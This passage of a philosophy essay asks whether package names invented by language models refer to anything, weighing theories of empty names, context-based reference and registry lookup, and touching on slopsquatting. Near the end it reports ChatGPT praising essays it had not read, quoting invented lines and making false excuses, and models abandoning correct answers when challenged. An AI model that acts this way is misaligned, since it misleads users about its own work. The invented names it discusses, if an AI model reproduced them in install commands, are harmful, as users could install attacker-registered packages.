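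Savage objects that Kripke's reasoning proves too much, using an example from the philosopher Nathan Salmon. Salmon gives the name "Noman" to the person who would have developed from a particular egg and a particular sperm that never met. "Noman" is empty, but it seems that it could have had a bearer. Yet if names can refer only through the dubbing of something that actually exists, then every empty name is necessarily empty, including "Noman". This counts against the general principle, but it gives little reason to think that invented package names could have had bearers, because they have nothing corresponding to the egg and the sperm. The software counterpart of Noman would be a package that a company had fully designed and then cancelled, but react-codeshift had no design behind it.

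### Error or make-believe

A name can refer to nothing for different reasons. Le Verrier tried to name a planet that turned out not to exist, while Conan Doyle never tried to name a real detective. Kripke thinks neither case should surprise anyone, because whatever conditions a name must meet to refer, people can mistakenly believe, or pretend, that it meets them.

The usual way to tell the two apart is by the intention of whoever introduced the name. Rouillé (2024), in *Names*, a set of seminar slides, calls a name "real" if someone introduced it intending to name something real, and "fictional" otherwise. By this test, "Vulcan" is a real name even though it is empty. Anyone who denies that language models have intentions therefore has to call "react-codeshift" a fictional name, like "Hamlet". This is an odd result, because fictional names typically come from a pretence that author and audience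 share, and a programmer who asks how to update some code does not expect fiction in reply.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless according to the main theories of what gives words their meaning, and accepts that result. Some of these theories require the right causal connections to the world, others an intention to communicate, and others speakers who follow conventions and could have done otherwise. Chatbots, at least those of 2023, meet none of these requirements. People still learn things from them, and Mallory explains this by proposing that users engage in make-believe, treating the text as the words of a fictional speaker.

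The idea comes from Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which objects serve as props that guide what people imagine. A prop does not need a maker with the right intentions. Walton describes cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears, which a passer-by could read and enjoy while knowing that nobody wrote it. Make-believe can also serve practical ends, such as finding an Italian town on the map by thinking of Italy as a boot. Mallory thinks that people use pocket calculators this way, "asking" them questions and reading the marks on the display as answers.

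On this theory, every word of a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, including the names of real packages, so the theory alone cannot explain how invented names differ from real ones. The difference must appear within the make-believe. Walton's account allows fictions to include real things, such as Baker Street in the Holmes stories, which is the actual street in London. Similarly, a fictional adviser who recommends numpy, a well-known Python package, can be recommending the actual package. There is no actual package for the adviser to recommend when it names react-codeshift.

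A user who wants working code is playing the game to learn about the real npm, so the adviser is right only if the package exists there. It doesn't, so the user should imagine that the adviser has made a mistake. In a novel, by contrast, the package would exist in the story. On this reading, react-codeshift is less like "Holmes" than like "Vulcan" in a play about Le Verrier, where the speaker is fictional but, within the fiction, sincere and wrong. Mallory does not discuss invented names, but the account seems to lead to this conclusion.

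The make-believe account fits less well once people use the name outside the conversation. A developer who runs an install command expects to get a package, and someone who was only pretending that the package existed would have no reason to run it. Mallory accepts that some users are mistaken about what they are dealing with, rather than pretending. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, discuss make-believe accounts of chatbots that imitate emotion, where it can be hard to say how far a user is playing along. With an install command, it is usually clear that the user is not. Whatever the model was doing, when people repeat an invented name in earnest, the name refers to nothing for the same reason that Le Verrier's did.

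### Mythical packages

Some philosophers accept nearly all of this but think the name still refers to something. Hamlet is not a person, but there is such a fictional character, and critics write books about him. Kripke takes this at face value. He thinks fictional characters are abstract things that exist because people have written certain works, much as nations exist because of what people do. Amie Thomasson defends the related view that a character depends on its author and on the survival of the work. Salmon extends the idea to failed science, so that Le Verrier unintentionally created a mythical planet. An invented package name might likewise refer to a mythical package.

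The main argument that invented names do refer comes from sentences that seem true and seem to be about invented things. As Rouillé sets it out, "Hamlet is a fictional character" is true, and a sentence of this form can be true only if its subject refers to something, so "Hamlet" refers. Similarly, it is true that the package react-codeshift combines features of two real tools and spread widely before anyone published it.

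For packages, however, such sentences are easy to restate without mythical objects, because what spread was a name. Churilov and Spracklen count text strings, and everything they report about invented packages can be restated in terms of strings. Kripke doubts that talk of fictional characters can always be replaced with talk of what people wrote. He may well be right about Hamlet, since critics compare characters and argue over whether two of them are the same, but nobody has yet needed to discuss an invented package such as react-codeshift the way critics discuss a character.

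Even if there are mythical packages, it is unclear whether a model's output could create one. Kripke thinks that fictional characters exist because of human activities, and that attempts to create them can fail. Gonzago, for example, is a character in a play that exists only within *Hamlet*. Because nobody wrote that play, there is no such fictional character, only a "fictional fictional" one.

His other example, Moloch, closely resembles the huggingface-cli case. Readers of the Bible have long taken "Moloch" to be the name of a god to whom people sacrificed children. The scholar Otto Eissfeldt argued that the word was really a term for a kind of sacrifice. If he was right, Kripke says, the biblical writers were not writing about a god called Moloch, not even a mythical one. Readers would have mistaken one kind of word for another, as models did when they took the name of a command for the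 name of a package. Eissfeldt's theory has since lost some of its following, but this does not affect the example. Kripke adds in a footnote that later religious writers probably did use "Moloch" for a mythical god. So a misreading may not by itself create even a mythical thing for a name to refer to, but people who later tell stories using the name can create one.

Rouillé quotes the philosopher Alberto Voltolini, who adds the condition that somebody has to step outside the pretence and reflect on it. If that is right, the mythical package react-codeshift owes its existence more to Eriksen, a security researcher who wrote about the name knowing that it had been empty, than to the model or the developers who copied the files. It would be strange if the files had referred since October to something that came into existence with Eriksen's article in January.

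The most serious objection is that the original users of such a name were not trying to talk about an abstract object. Braun (2005), in *Empty names, fictional names, mythical names*, groups "Vulcan" with "Pegasus" as mythical names and asks whether such names are really empty. One of Braun's arguments, as *Priest's Reply to the Paradoxes of Nonexistence is Not Fully General* (2006) reconstructs it, is that Le Verrier introduced "Vulcan" for a planet that disturbed Mercury's orbit. An abstract object is not a planet and cannot disturb an orbit. So even if people today can use "Vulcan" for a mythical planet, Le Verrier's own uses did not refer to it. The same argument applies to package names, because the skill files contained instructions for agents to run react-codeshift, and an abstract object cannot be run.

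Kripke holds, in passages that Rouillé quotes from the lectures *Reference and Existence*, that "Hamlet" referred to nothing when Shakespeare first used it and that only a later, extended use of the name is about the character. The rival view therefore mainly explains how people use invented names afterwards. Even on that view, a name the model invents refers to nothing when the model first produces it.

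### Five models and one name

All five of Churilov's models have 104 invented package names in common, and it is natural to say that they recommend the same nonexistent packages. If an invented name refers to nothing, it is not obvious how they can do so.

Peter Geach published the classic version of this puzzle in 1967. Hob thinks that a witch has harmed Bob's mare, and Nob wonders whether the same witch killed Cob's sow. This report could be correct even though there are no witches, which makes it hard to say what "the same witch" means. It cannot mean that there is a witch whom both men have in mind. It also need not mean that Nob is wondering about "the witch Hob suspects", since Nob may never have heard of Hob's suspicion. Perhaps both men heard the same village rumor about a witch.

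Hob and Nob may be thinking of the same witch because their thoughts have a common source in the rumor. Sainsbury's theory of names makes this precise. Each name begins with one originating use, which does not defer to any earlier use, and a later use belongs to the same name only if it derives from that origin in the right way. A name can meet these conditions without having a bearer. "Vulcan" has an origin and a community of users, so people can agree and disagree about Vulcan. Sainsbury imagines an atheist who studies a people's belief in a spirit called Bahlam. To contradict them by saying that Bahlam does not exist, the atheist has to use their name for the spirit, but can do so without sharing their belief.

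This settles what happens when people merely repeat an invented name. The copied skill files contain one name with one origin, and Eriksen used that same name to report that no such package existed. Repetition had given the name a use that others could take up, including to deny that there was any such package, but the name still had no bearer.

In Sainsbury's view, names that are spelled the same only by coincidence are different names. Suppose someone calls a very tall man "Shorty", the nickname dies out, and years later someone else independently has the same idea. The man has then been given two names, not one name twice. Likewise, if five models each put together the same package name from familiar parts, they have produced five names with the same spelling. Those names are not about the same thing, just as similar myths from unrelated peoples are not.

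Whether a shared name is one name or five thus depends on how the models came to produce it. Their outputs have a common source if they all learned an informal name from the same documentation, but not if each model overextended a naming convention. One could check by searching the training text for each name, but outsiders can do this only where a developer has published that text.

A common source may not be enough either, because Sainsbury requires later users to intend, at least implicitly, to use the name as others do. This requirement is easy to meet. A child who says "ephalant" shows the intention by accepting correction, and even a chimpanzee can try to reach a banana without having the concept of a banana. Models also accept corrections, often readily. But a correction in one conversation normally leaves the model itself unchanged, and it may well produce the same wrong name for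 the next user. If that disqualifies the model from taking part in a practice, then every answer starts a new name, and a model that invents the same package in ten separate conversations would have introduced ten names.

Sainsbury's theory also poses a problem for the view that invented names are empty. He allows the same name to have different spellings, as with "Clodius" and "Claudius", because an imperfect copy is still a copy. Many of the shared names look like misspellings. Where a model has in effect miscopied a real package's name, the result would be a misspelling of that name and so would not be empty.

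## The view that an invented name refers to the real thing the context points to

A travel guide that recommends the temples of "Kyotto" is still about Kyoto. If a model garbles the name of a real package in the same way, its output is presumably about that package. Some philosophers would go further and say that the circumstances and the surrounding text can give even an entirely new name a referent. Their arguments come mostly from a dispute about names that people asked a model to make up.

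### The Marion Starlight task

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine bibliotechnism, their name for the view that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries or printing presses. On this view, models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. Their output can refer to something only because human writers referred to it first.

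When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. Lederman and Mahowald call this basic reference, and by their definition only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce it. The same word in a later printing has derivative reference, because a causal chain connects it to what the biographer wrote. The name on a copy still refers to Shakespeare even if nobody supervised the copying, as when a loose page flies into a malfunctioning photocopier.

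Derivative reference also covers sentences that nobody has written before. The words come from human texts, and the model combines them in a way that depends on what makes those texts intelligible. A sentence can be false and still be meaningful, such as "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which a program might produce by swapping names at random.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them, so that the user could guess who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", an 18th-century author of a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy. Starlight grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, which ran the Reign of Terror, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction that ended it. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But no human text had used it for him,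 so its reference can't come from earlier use. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

Lederman and Mahowald think the problem shows more clearly in another task, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. Nobody can have referred to the parts before, because they did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald do not report running this task, but they infer from other experiments that models could do it, and that inference seems safe.

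### Looking for a human intention

Someone who denies that models have intentions could still say that a person's intention determines what "Marion Starlight" refers to. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might have the relevant intention.

Many models are trained partly on people's ratings of their answers, and some philosophers think this connects the models' words to the world. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without this training also write text that seems meaningful. They conjecture that such models could also do the Marion Starlight task well enough.

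The intention may instead come from the model's makers. A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the reading refers to that temperature because the makers meant every reading to work that way. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the same text had a meaning only when it came from the chatbot team's model.

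The person who writes the prompt may intend the new name to belong to whoever the text describes best. Lederman and Mahowald object by imagining a model that is fed random prompts, one of which happens to match theirs word for word. They think the answer would still refer to Robespierre, though no user intended anything. This is probably their weakest objection, because few people have firm intuitions about such a case. By their own account, randomly generated words do not even form a meaningful request.

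Cappelen and Dever hold that a text can get its meaning from how readers would understand it. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising option for a bibliotechnist, but they worry that it makes too many things meaningful. Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain. Listeners could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog would not have used an English word.

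Human intentions help even less with package names than in the guessing game. Someone who asks how to upload a model to Hugging Face wants a tool that works but usually has no particular tool in mind, so the user's intentions can't determine which package the answer is about.

### The model's own attitudes

The problem goes away if the model itself has intentions. On the standard theory, from Kripke, people introduce a new name by intending to use it for a particular individual. A model that intended to refer to Robespierre could introduce "Marion Starlight" in this way.

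Lederman and Mahowald defend this possibility with interpretationism, a view they trace to philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers many different circumstances and is easy to use. "My friend wants coffee" is a good explanation because it predicts, for example, that the friend will not want more after drinking a lot of it, which no one could work out from the physics of the friend's atoms. "The apple wants to fall" is a poor explanation because nobody can tell independently when an apple wants to fall.

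Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model may then write that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The training data and the model's weights explain these answers, but the answers are much easier to predict if we assume the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. This approach can still work when the model invents some details. If the model claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, assuming it believes this helps us predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu contradict one another badly enough, attributing beliefs about Lu to the model no longer explains anything.

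Lederman and Mahowald say that novel reference provides some evidence that models have attitudes, at least for people who give interpretationism some credence. They also have some sympathy for the opposite response, that "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone.

Even if models have attitudes, that alone does not give an invented package name a referent. A model that writes `pip install react-codeshift` might believe that a package of that name exists, or it might have a real package in mind and get the name wrong. Only in the second case would it be referring to something. In the first, it would fail to refer, as Le Verrier did when he used "Vulcan" for a planet that does not exist.

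### Reference without intention

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that what models write is meaningful, but deny that this requires intentions, even in people. A speaker who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by mistake. The sentence is then meaningful but false, and would be marked wrong in a trivia contest, even though the speaker meant to say something true about cats.

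On this view, what a new name refers to depends on the circumstances that caused someone to introduce it and on how the surrounding discourse constrains its interpretation. Roughly, a situation in the world prompts someone to speak, their words describe that situation, and the new name refers to something prominent in it. People can then investigate what the name refers to, and the person who introduced it can be wrong about this.

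To show this, Stone and Stojnić replace GPT-4 with a human friend who is hazy about French history. The friend wants to describe Paul Barras but misremembers the facts. The result is a text about a "Marion Starlight" who wrote a famous pamphlet against the monarchy, played a critical role in the Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Stone and Stojnić think that this text is about Robespierre, whatever the friend had in mind. If so, the same text from GPT-4 can be about Robespierre without any intention on GPT-4's part. (They present this as a reply to the claim that the name can refer to Robespierre only if GPT-4 intended it to, which is stronger than what Lederman and Mahowald actually say.)

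The example is less clear than Stone and Stojnić suggest. Barras helped to overthrow Robespierre and lived until 1829. If the friend revealed at the end of the game that the answer was Barras, the other player would complain that Barras was never executed. That complaint would make sense only if the text were about Barras. The rules also support this reading, since the player must choose a person first and then make up a name for that person.

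On the other hand, a player who guessed Robespierre would have solved the puzzle the friend actually set. The facts the friend half remembers also probably come from something historians wrote about Robespierre, so the causal history may lead to him as well. We could use Kripke's distinction and say that Barras is the speaker's referent and Robespierre is the name's semantic referent. But that assumes the text alone can give the name a semantic referent, which the complaining player would dispute.

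Their other example is more convincing. A friend draws a rooster and a frog and says "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant to give the names the other way around. The sentence explicitly assigns the names, and everyone else can reasonably hold the friend to it.

An invented package name differs from both examples. In the guessing game, both sides know that "Marion Starlight" is new, because the prompt asks for a made-up name. In the drawing, the friend introduces the names in front of an audience. But a model that writes `pip install huggingface-cli` uses the name as if it already existed, and the line makes sense only if a package has that name. Applying the theory of new names here would mean saying that the model coined a name by accident while appearing to use an existing one. It's more natural to ask whether the wrong name is a version of some real name, or borrowed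 from something related.

### Wrong names for real software

Stone and Stojnić's theory of misspelling holds that people produce a word by selecting it from a mental lexicon, where they store the words they know. The item they select determines which word they have written, however badly they misspell it. If a model selects the name of a real package and garbles it, the output is a misspelling of that name and refers to that package.

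Registries allow some variation in names. PyPI treats huggingface-hub and huggingface_hub as the same name, and Churilov removed one of Claude Haiku 4.5's apparent inventions because it was only a spelling variant of an existing package. But PyPI's rules cover little more than punctuation and capital letters, so PyPI does not match a name with a wrong letter to the package it resembles.

It is hard to tell from the output whether a model has garbled a real name. When a person types "reqeusts", we assume that they know the name of the Python package requests and mistyped it. A model builds a name out of pieces of text, and it can produce something close to a real name without having selected that name. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models internally distinguish different senses of a word. This evidence makes it reasonable to speak of a model selecting a name, but it doesn't show whether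 a model did so in any particular near miss. About half of the names that every one of Churilov's models invents are one edit away from a real package's name, and whether the models selected the real name in these cases is an open question.

Module names used as package names make a stronger case for the view. Python programmers install a package called opencv-python but load it as cv2. A model that writes `pip install cv2` has used a name that programmers have applied to that module for years. In Lederman and Mahowald's terms, the name has derivative reference to the module, which we can explain without attributing any attitudes to the model. The model has used the module's name where pip expects the package's name. A bookseller asked for *Captain Ahab* will fetch *Moby-Dick*, but pip can't infer the intended package in this way.

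Hillah and colleagues found that on realistic tasks, the only apparent inventions were cv2 and dateutil (the module of the package python-dateutil), and that every model produced them equally often. Both names were correct, because the models had used them to load modules. Churilov also accepts module names in lines that load a module. But if a name appears even once in an install command, he keeps it as a possible invention, because pip would fetch whatever package had exactly that name. That rule makes sense in a study of security risks, but it doesn't show that the name in the command refers to nothing, since a colleague who heard "install cv2" would know what to install.

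Software can imitate the colleague to some extent. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a program that checks the package names in model-written code, using a list of 24 module names and the packages they belong to. The program consults the list only if PyPI returns a 404 error. If an attacker registered a package called cv2, the module name for OpenCV, PyPI would return that package and the program wouldn't consult the list, though a separate check should flag the package as suspicious. So the program connects a name to the package the programmer probably wanted only until someone else registers that name, whereas the programmer would still mean OpenCV after the attack.

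Like cv2, huggingface-cli was already the name of something real. PromptRiskDB, a collection of AI security cases, lists "how to upload a model to huggingface?" as one of the questions that led to the name. Hugging Face's documentation at the time described the command huggingface-cli as a way to do that, among other things. The context therefore points to one tool, and the string was that tool's name. The same string has also been a correct install name elsewhere, in the installer Homebrew. A change to Hugging Face's documentation by julien-c, *Update CLI references from huggingface-cli to hf*, replaces `brew install huggingface-cli` with `brew install hf`. This change doesn't show whether the Homebrew version already existed in 2023.

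When a programmer recommends the pip command for "huggingface-cli" to a colleague, the name's speaker's referent is the real tool, or more exactly huggingface_hub, the package that contains it. In Kripke's example of the man raking leaves, the name the speaker uses for him belongs to someone else. But before Lanyado's upload, no package was named "huggingface-cli", so the programmer's use of the name had a speaker's referent but no semantic referent.

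If interpretationism is right, a model can have a speaker's referent in the same way, and even if it is wrong, the model's output still has derivative reference to the command. So an English sentence such as "use huggingface-cli to upload your model" was about the real command, and was true at the time.

The install command is different, as one of Stone and Stojnić's examples suggests. A doctor points at Room 9 and says "She should receive her medication in two hours". The doctor means Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the nurse gives the medication to Jane. Stone and Stojnić say that the nurse can rightly claim to have followed the instruction. Pip is in much the same position, because by the conventions of the command, the word after `pip install` is the name of a package on PyPI, and no package there had that name. Someone who thinks that intentions don't fix reference can't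 appeal to the intended tool to give the command a referent.

### When nothing fits, or several things do

Some invented names have no such history. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The researchers asked the model for Python packages that work with tools from the ECMWF, a European weather forecasting center. It named some real packages, such as cffi and iris, and two that do not exist, ecmwfr and pyeawr.

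A package named ecmwfr exists for the programming language R and downloads the center's data, so the model may have recommended a real package in the wrong language. There is no similar explanation for pyeawr. The only description available is the task itself, and several real Python packages do parts of it, including ecmwf-api-client and eccodes, so it would be arbitrary to say that pyeawr refers to any one of them. The paper proposes editing the model to better distinguish real names from plausible ones, instead of replacing each wrong name with a particular right one. It does not try to find an intended package.

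The name react-codeshift has two obvious candidate referents, jscodeshift and react-codemod, whose names Eriksen thinks it combines. The context fits both, so according to classical descriptivism the name refers to neither. Stone and Stojnić's theory probably implies the same, unless one tool was more prominent in the text. An intention could settle which tool the name refers to, because a person who runs two names together can often say which one they meant. Whether the model had anything in mind would therefore matter most in a case like this.

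Marion Starlight has a similar problem, because most of GPT-4's description also fits Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon, who sat on the Committee of Public Safety with Robespierre and were guillotined with him on 28 July 1794. Readers think of Robespierre mainly because he is by far the most famous of the three, and people who play this kind of game expect someone famous. Few software packages are that much better known than their rivals.

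If no software does what the text describes, context can't supply a referent. An intention wouldn't help either, because there would be no real package for it to be about. The view can therefore be right about huggingface-cli and cv2 but wrong about a name like pyeawr.

### How to tell whether there was a target

Follow-up questions can help identify what an invented name refers to. Lederman and Mahowald's discussion of Lu suggests asking for more details and seeing whether they fit together. For huggingface-cli, one could ask who maintains the package, where its source code is and which commands it offers, each in a new copy of the conversation. If the answers keep matching huggingface_hub, the model was probably referring to that package.

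Evidence that an invented name refers to a real package should include details that match that package and could not be guessed from the name. Consistent answers are not enough, because a model can invent a package and describe it coherently, just as it can place Lu at Harvard and then in Cambridge. For example, if the file paths in the react-codeshift skill files matched real files in jscodeshift but not in react-codemod, that would be a reason to think the name referred to jscodeshift.

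One can also tell the model that the package does not exist and see what it offers instead. Stone and Stojnić point out that chatbots retract and adjust earlier claims when faced with inconsistencies, and they explain this by the rules of conversation, without appealing to intentions. But models also tend to back down from correct answers when users challenge them, so a fair test would include real packages that the user falsely says do not exist.

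The replacement may also be misleading, because the model may have solved the task again instead of correcting the name. Tasks with several equally good packages would be the most informative. If a model writes a slightly wrong version of one package's name and always switches to that package when corrected, the invented name probably referred to it.

A model's own account of what it meant is much less reliable. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025, in which ChatGPT praised essays it had not read and quoted lines she had not written. When she objected, it said that it could usually read articles on Medium but had trouble with Substack, although it had not read the Medium articles either.

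Asking the model who Marion Starlight is after it has described her would not show whom it meant when it first used the name, because it can work out the answer from the description, just as a reader can. A better test would be to stop the text right after the name first appears and let the model continue it many times. If nearly every continuation describes Robespierre, the choice of him was fixed before the description began. If some describe Robespierre, others Napoleon and others Marie Curie, the model did not intend any particular person when it produced the name. Stone and Stojnić could still say that each finished text gives the name a referent, but Lederman and Mahowald's explanation would not apply, because it depends on such an intention.

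The same test would work for package names if a researcher stopped the answer right after the install command. Churilov's data can't show how many of the shared names had a target, because he collected only one answer per question from each model and asked no follow-up questions.

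## The view that an invented name refers to whatever is registered under it

pip installs whatever package PyPI returns for the name in a model's install command. On the registry view, the name refers to that package, regardless of intentions, documentation or earlier uses.

### The name as a lookup

Let *H*(*s*, *r*, *t*) be the package that registry *r* holds under the string *s* at time *t*. If there is no such package, *H* is undefined. On this view, the name *s* in an install command refers to *H*(*s*, *r*, *t*), or to nothing where *H* is undefined.

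| String and registry | Time | Value of *H* |
|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli on PyPI | Before Lanyado's upload | Undefined |
| huggingface-cli on PyPI | After the upload | Lanyado's empty package |
| Ten names of former malware on PyPI | After the malware's removal | Undefined again |
| Thirteen names of former malware on npm | After the malware's removal | npm's placeholders |

Some strings can never have a value because the registries' rules would reject them as names. Churilov discarded 81 supposed PyPI names and 150 supposed npm names for this reason, including some that contained a space. He also found a PyPI project that was registered but had no files. Pip has nothing to install under that name, so *H* is undefined there too.

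The view requires very little of the people who use a name. Someone who talks about Feynman needs either a description of him or a link to earlier speakers, whereas someone who runs an install command only needs to spell the string correctly. What is registered under a name is also public, and anyone can usually find out when it changed. Churilov's latest results depend on being able to check this. His earlier versions used package lists that were older than his test, so they counted 84 PyPI names and 77 npm names as invented when those names already had packages at the time the models produced them.

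Some expressions in ordinary language work similarly. Kaplan (1978), in *Dthat*, separates the meaning of a sentence from the content of a particular use of it. "It is raining" always has the same meaning, but each use is about a particular time, so what someone says with it on Monday differs from what someone says with it on Tuesday. A package name might likewise have a constant meaning, the rule *H*, while the package it refers to varies.

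The referent then depends on whether *t* is the time when the model writes the command or the time when somebody runs it. Suppose that a model wrote the command for huggingface-cli in November 2023 and a programmer ran it in February. Kaplan takes the time from the utterance, which would mean that the model referred to nothing, because nobody had registered the name yet. But a sign on a shop door that reads "closed now" refers to the moment when somebody reads it, and install commands in old manuals work the same way. The people who write them expect them to fetch whatever the registry holds when a reader runs them. The registry view is therefore more plausible if *t* is the time when somebody runs the command.

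Which registry applies can also depend on the reader. Many companies set up their installers to check a private registry as well as PyPI. Churilov cites a 2021 disclosure by the security researcher Alex Birsan, who showed that an installer may silently replace a company's internal package with a public one of the same name. Two people who run the same line at the same moment can therefore get different packages, and on the registry view the line refers to something different for each of them.

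### Who decides what the registry holds

The first person to upload something under a name usually decides what the name belongs to, but outsiders cannot register many of the names that models invent. Churilov sent his list of shared inventions to PyPI's security team and to Socket, which reviewed the 18 npm names and found that an outsider could register 12. Of the other six, four begin with the Ember organization's reserved prefix, one already belonged to a published package, and one belonged to a placeholder that npm had put there for security reasons.

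PyPI's team reported that outsiders could register 41 of the names on the list, but did not say which. By Churilov's later count, the list contained 121 PyPI names (he had first reported 109), so PyPI's list of prohibited names and its spelling rules blocked about two-thirds of them. The share could differ for Churilov's corrected list, because more than a quarter of those 121 names failed his later checks. He has asked PyPI to identify the 41 names.

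On the registry view, registry staff who have nothing to do with the model's output partly determine what an invented name can come to refer to. When npm removes malware, it can leave a placeholder under the same name. If a model recommends that name for reading spreadsheets, the view has the especially odd implication that the model has recommended a placeholder for reading spreadsheets.

### The dispute over web addresses

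Web engineers argued over a very similar view in the early 2000s. They were planning a "Semantic Web", in which people would publish facts in a form that programs could use. To name the things these facts were about, they wanted to use Uniform Resource Identifiers (URIs), the most familiar of which are web addresses. URIs would name all sorts of things, including things no browser can fetch, such as the Eiffel Tower. The engineers therefore needed to know what makes a URI refer to one thing and not another.

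Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, thought that the owner of a URI decides what it identifies. In November 2002, Mark Baker objected on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. He argued that a publisher can say what a URI *should* identify, but that people's use of it determines what it does identify. Berners-Lee (2002) replied that this is true of natural language but not of technical standards. He argued that if misuse could change meanings, people who forge email headers could undermine the whole system. In his account, the standard for URIs leads to the standard for web traffic, which gives authority to the owner of each domain.

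Sabin (2002) had already questioned whether domain owners have that much authority. Existing mechanisms let owners decide which machine a domain name leads to and what that machine sends back, but Sabin saw nothing in them that also lets owners decide what an address means.

W3C's *Architecture of the World Wide Web, Volume One* (2004) nevertheless adopted the ownership rule. Each URI identifies one resource, which can be anything, and the URI's owner has the right to choose which resource it identifies or to transfer this right. An owner could also change a URI's meaning later. Hawke (2003) thought only social pressure discouraged this, except where a cryptographic hash ties the identifier to unchanging content.

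The ownership rule differs from *H*. Berners-Lee (2003), in *New issue*, calls ownership primary and lookup secondary. He says that someone who breaks into a server and replaces its files does not change what the URI means, but will "just break a machine for a while". Similarly, if a thief steals the password for numpy's PyPI account and uploads malware, pip will install the malware, but by the ownership rule "numpy" still refers to the package that its maintainers make.

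Ownership is therefore a better guide than lookup to what a stolen name refers to. Berners-Lee wanted to stop people who misuse a name from overruling its owner. But ownership doesn't help with slopsquatting, because the person misusing the invented name was the first to register it and so is its rightful owner.

The rule also implies that many invented addresses refer to nothing, such as those of the invented pages on real domains in Unit 42's test. The owners of those domains have the right to associate the addresses with something, but apparently have not done so.

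Pat Hayes, an AI researcher who worked on the formal semantics of the Semantic Web, objected that the ownership rule confuses what a URI means with what somebody intends it to mean (Hayes 2003). In a longer message, Hayes called the demand that each URI identify exactly one thing "crazy". People use an email address to refer to a person, a mailbox or a computer, and the context shows which. When Berners-Lee (2007) insisted that "Unlike a word, a URI has an owner", Hayes (2007) asked how an owner could attach a URI to the planet Venus, or to a pet cat, except by describing the planet or the cat. He argued that no finite description can rule out every other candidate.

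This objection has much less force for packages. Hayes and Halpin's *In Defense of Ambiguity* distinguishes access from reference. A name gives access to a thing if it provides a causal path to it, as a web address does to a page, and refers to a thing if people use it to mention that thing. Whoever registers a package name can deliver the package itself over the internet, which nobody can do with Venus, so users don't need a description to find out which package the owner means.

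Hayes and Halpin deny that access determines reference, because people can use a URI that gives access to one thing to refer to another. Something like this happened with huggingface-cli after Lanyado uploaded a package under that name. The install command then gave access to his package, but the people who repeated the command were presumably still referring to Hugging Face's tool.

Harry Halpin developed Baker's idea further in a doctoral thesis, *Sense and Reference on the Web* (2009). Halpin argues that a URI means whatever a community uses it to mean, because identifiers, like words, exist to help people coordinate. He proposed working out these uses from how people respond to search results. This approach counts against the registry view in the case of react-codeshift, because the copied skill files used it as the name of a tool for rewriting React code, and Eriksen's upload of an empty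 package did not change that use.

W3C's architecture group eventually settled for a narrower rule. According to Hayes and Halpin, if a request for a URI succeeds, the URI identifies something that a message can convey, such as a document. If the request returns an error, what kind of thing the URI identifies is unknown. Under this rule, therefore, a 404 error does not prove that an address refers to nothing.

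### Naming what does not exist yet

A defender of the registry view might say that an invented name refers to its future bearer even before anyone registers it. Kaplan discussed a similar idea in an earlier paper, *Quantifying In* (1968), where he imagined solemnly declaring that the first child born in the twenty-second century would be named "Newman 1". He was unwilling to accept that such a declaration could create a name.

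Kaplan's approach in *Dthat* is more permissive. When a speaker points at someone and says "he is suspicious", the pointing determines who the speaker is talking about, but it is not part of what the speaker says. Kaplan suggests that a description can work in the same way, and he introduces the word "dthat" for this purpose. If John is the only spy, someone who says "dthat [the spy] is suspicious" says only that John is suspicious. A speaker in 2026 could apparently use "dthat [the first child born in the twenty-second century]" to talk directly about a child whose parents have not yet been born.

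If invented names worked like this, "huggingface-cli" would have referred from the start to the first package anyone would register under the name. But Kaplan's method requires someone to decide to use a word this way, and nobody had decided this about "huggingface-cli".

"Newman 1" would also always refer to the same person, whereas the value of *H* can change. If PyPI removed a package and somebody else registered the name, pip would install the new package, but a name that worked like "Newman 1" would still refer to the old one. The comparison therefore supports a different view from the one that fits the installer. Most invented names would probably not get a referent on either view, because people seldom register the names that models invent, whereas there will almost certainly be a first child of the twenty-second century.

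There is also a more general reason to doubt that anyone can refer to a particular thing before it exists. Adams (1986), in *Time and Thisness*, argues that there are not yet any propositions about particular future individuals, only propositions about whoever will fit some description. He was born in 1937, and in 1935 history could still have gone on without him. Similarly, Lanyado could have picked another name for his test, or somebody else could have uploaded a package under that name first. Until he uploaded his package, nothing connected the string with it in particular.

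Adams's argument still allows a model to make a general claim about whatever package will have the name in the future. But someone who writes an install command is normally giving advice about software that people can install today.

### Letting the receiver decide

Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book, *Making AI Intelligible*, offers the registry view some support. They argue that theories of meaning have focused too much on features of human speakers, such as their intentions, and that a theory for AI systems should be more general. They allow the receiver's side to help determine what an output means. This could explain why a lookup after the model has finished writing can affect what the model's words refer to.

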